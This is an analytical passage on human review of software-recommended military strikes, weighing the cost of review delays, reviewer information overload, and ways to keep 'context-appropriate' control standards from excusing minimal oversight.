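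The harm caused by delaying a strike to check the target depends on what the enemy can do in the meantime. Suppose there is an 89 per cent chance that a truck is a rocket launcher whose crew kills two people an hour, and an 11 per cent chance that it is a civilian truck carrying four people. A ten-minute check allows about 0.30 expected deaths from rocket fire. If it catches 80 per cent of mistaken identifications, it prevents about 0.35 expected civilian deaths. The check is therefore barely worth making, provided that every life counts equally and the check never causes staff to reject a real launcher. If it takes longer than about 12 minutes, the expected deaths from rocket fire exceed the civilian deaths it prevents.

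The same check has almost no downside when the target is a building that threatens nobody that day. The objection therefore supports keeping the review short for launchers that are firing, but not for old database entries. It is also weaker where few civilians are present, as with a warship far from shipping lanes, because a procedure that depends on context would already require less review there.

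Deptula's doubt remains serious for a large war fought near towns. Before the fighting begins, staff can map schools, record farming seasons and specify the conditions in which a system has been tested, but they will still have less time than they need for each moving target. A commander would then have to choose between attacking fewer launchers and accepting more mistaken strikes. Measured detection rates would at least let the commander estimate how many more mistaken strikes to expect.

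### Too much information

Adding dates, origins and warnings to a file could make reviewers worse at their job, because these take time to read. Someone who reads 240 words a minute can read 288 words in 72 seconds, or 96 words in 24 seconds, with no time left to look at the image or think.

The display should therefore first show whatever could change the decision, such as an expired fact, untested conditions or a civilian explanation that nobody has ruled out. Reviewers can open the rest if they need it. Some protections work without the reviewer having to read anything. For example, if the software withholds a target because its building record has expired, even a tired reviewer can't miss the problem.

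Even a short display should list what the software did not check. A line such as "No school in the 2019 database; current maps not searched" takes only a few seconds to read.

A headquarters could plant errors in test recommendations to help decide how much information to show reviewers. It could give half the reviewers a short display and half a long one, allow both groups the same time, and compare how many errors they catch and how many sound targets they reject. Asking reviewers which display they trust more would not be enough, because trust is useful only when the recommendation is right.

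### A standard that could excuse almost anything

A requirement for "context-appropriate" control can justify very little control if the people using a weapon also decide what is appropriate. A commander could call a ten-second review appropriate because the war is moving fast, even if the commander's own timetable set that pace. The British policy allows limits to be set in advance, and that allowance could be stretched from one hour in an empty desert to several weeks over a city.

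A force can make the phrase harder to abuse by deciding before an operation what each situation requires. The table gives an invented example.

| Situation | Minimum review | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Troops under fire from a visible position | Look for civilians in live video | Commander on the spot |
| Moving vehicle, no attack under way | Find a second, independent sign and check for innocent explanations | Headquarters |
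| Fixed building | Obtain a recent image and an outside review of civilian life | Headquarters |
| A key fact has expired and staff cannot replace it | Explain why the strike cannot wait | One level higher than usual |

Officers should be free to apply more than the minimum oversight. Anyone who wants to apply less should have to give a written reason, and any permission to do so should lapse after a fixed time. Some requirements should have no exceptions, including that the reviewer can refuse a strike and that a refusal stops it until someone with higher authority takes responsibility for it.

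This does not fully solve the problem, because a government can set weak minimums or classify too many situations as emergencies. Earlier American rules on self-defence strikes in Somalia show how widely an exception can apply when advisers accompany local troops. But written categories let inspectors compare a claim that troops were under fire with the video and radio records from that hour, and count how often a command uses each category. If a command lists 900 of its 1,000 strikes as urgent, and many of those were on buildings, inspectors can review those building strikes first.
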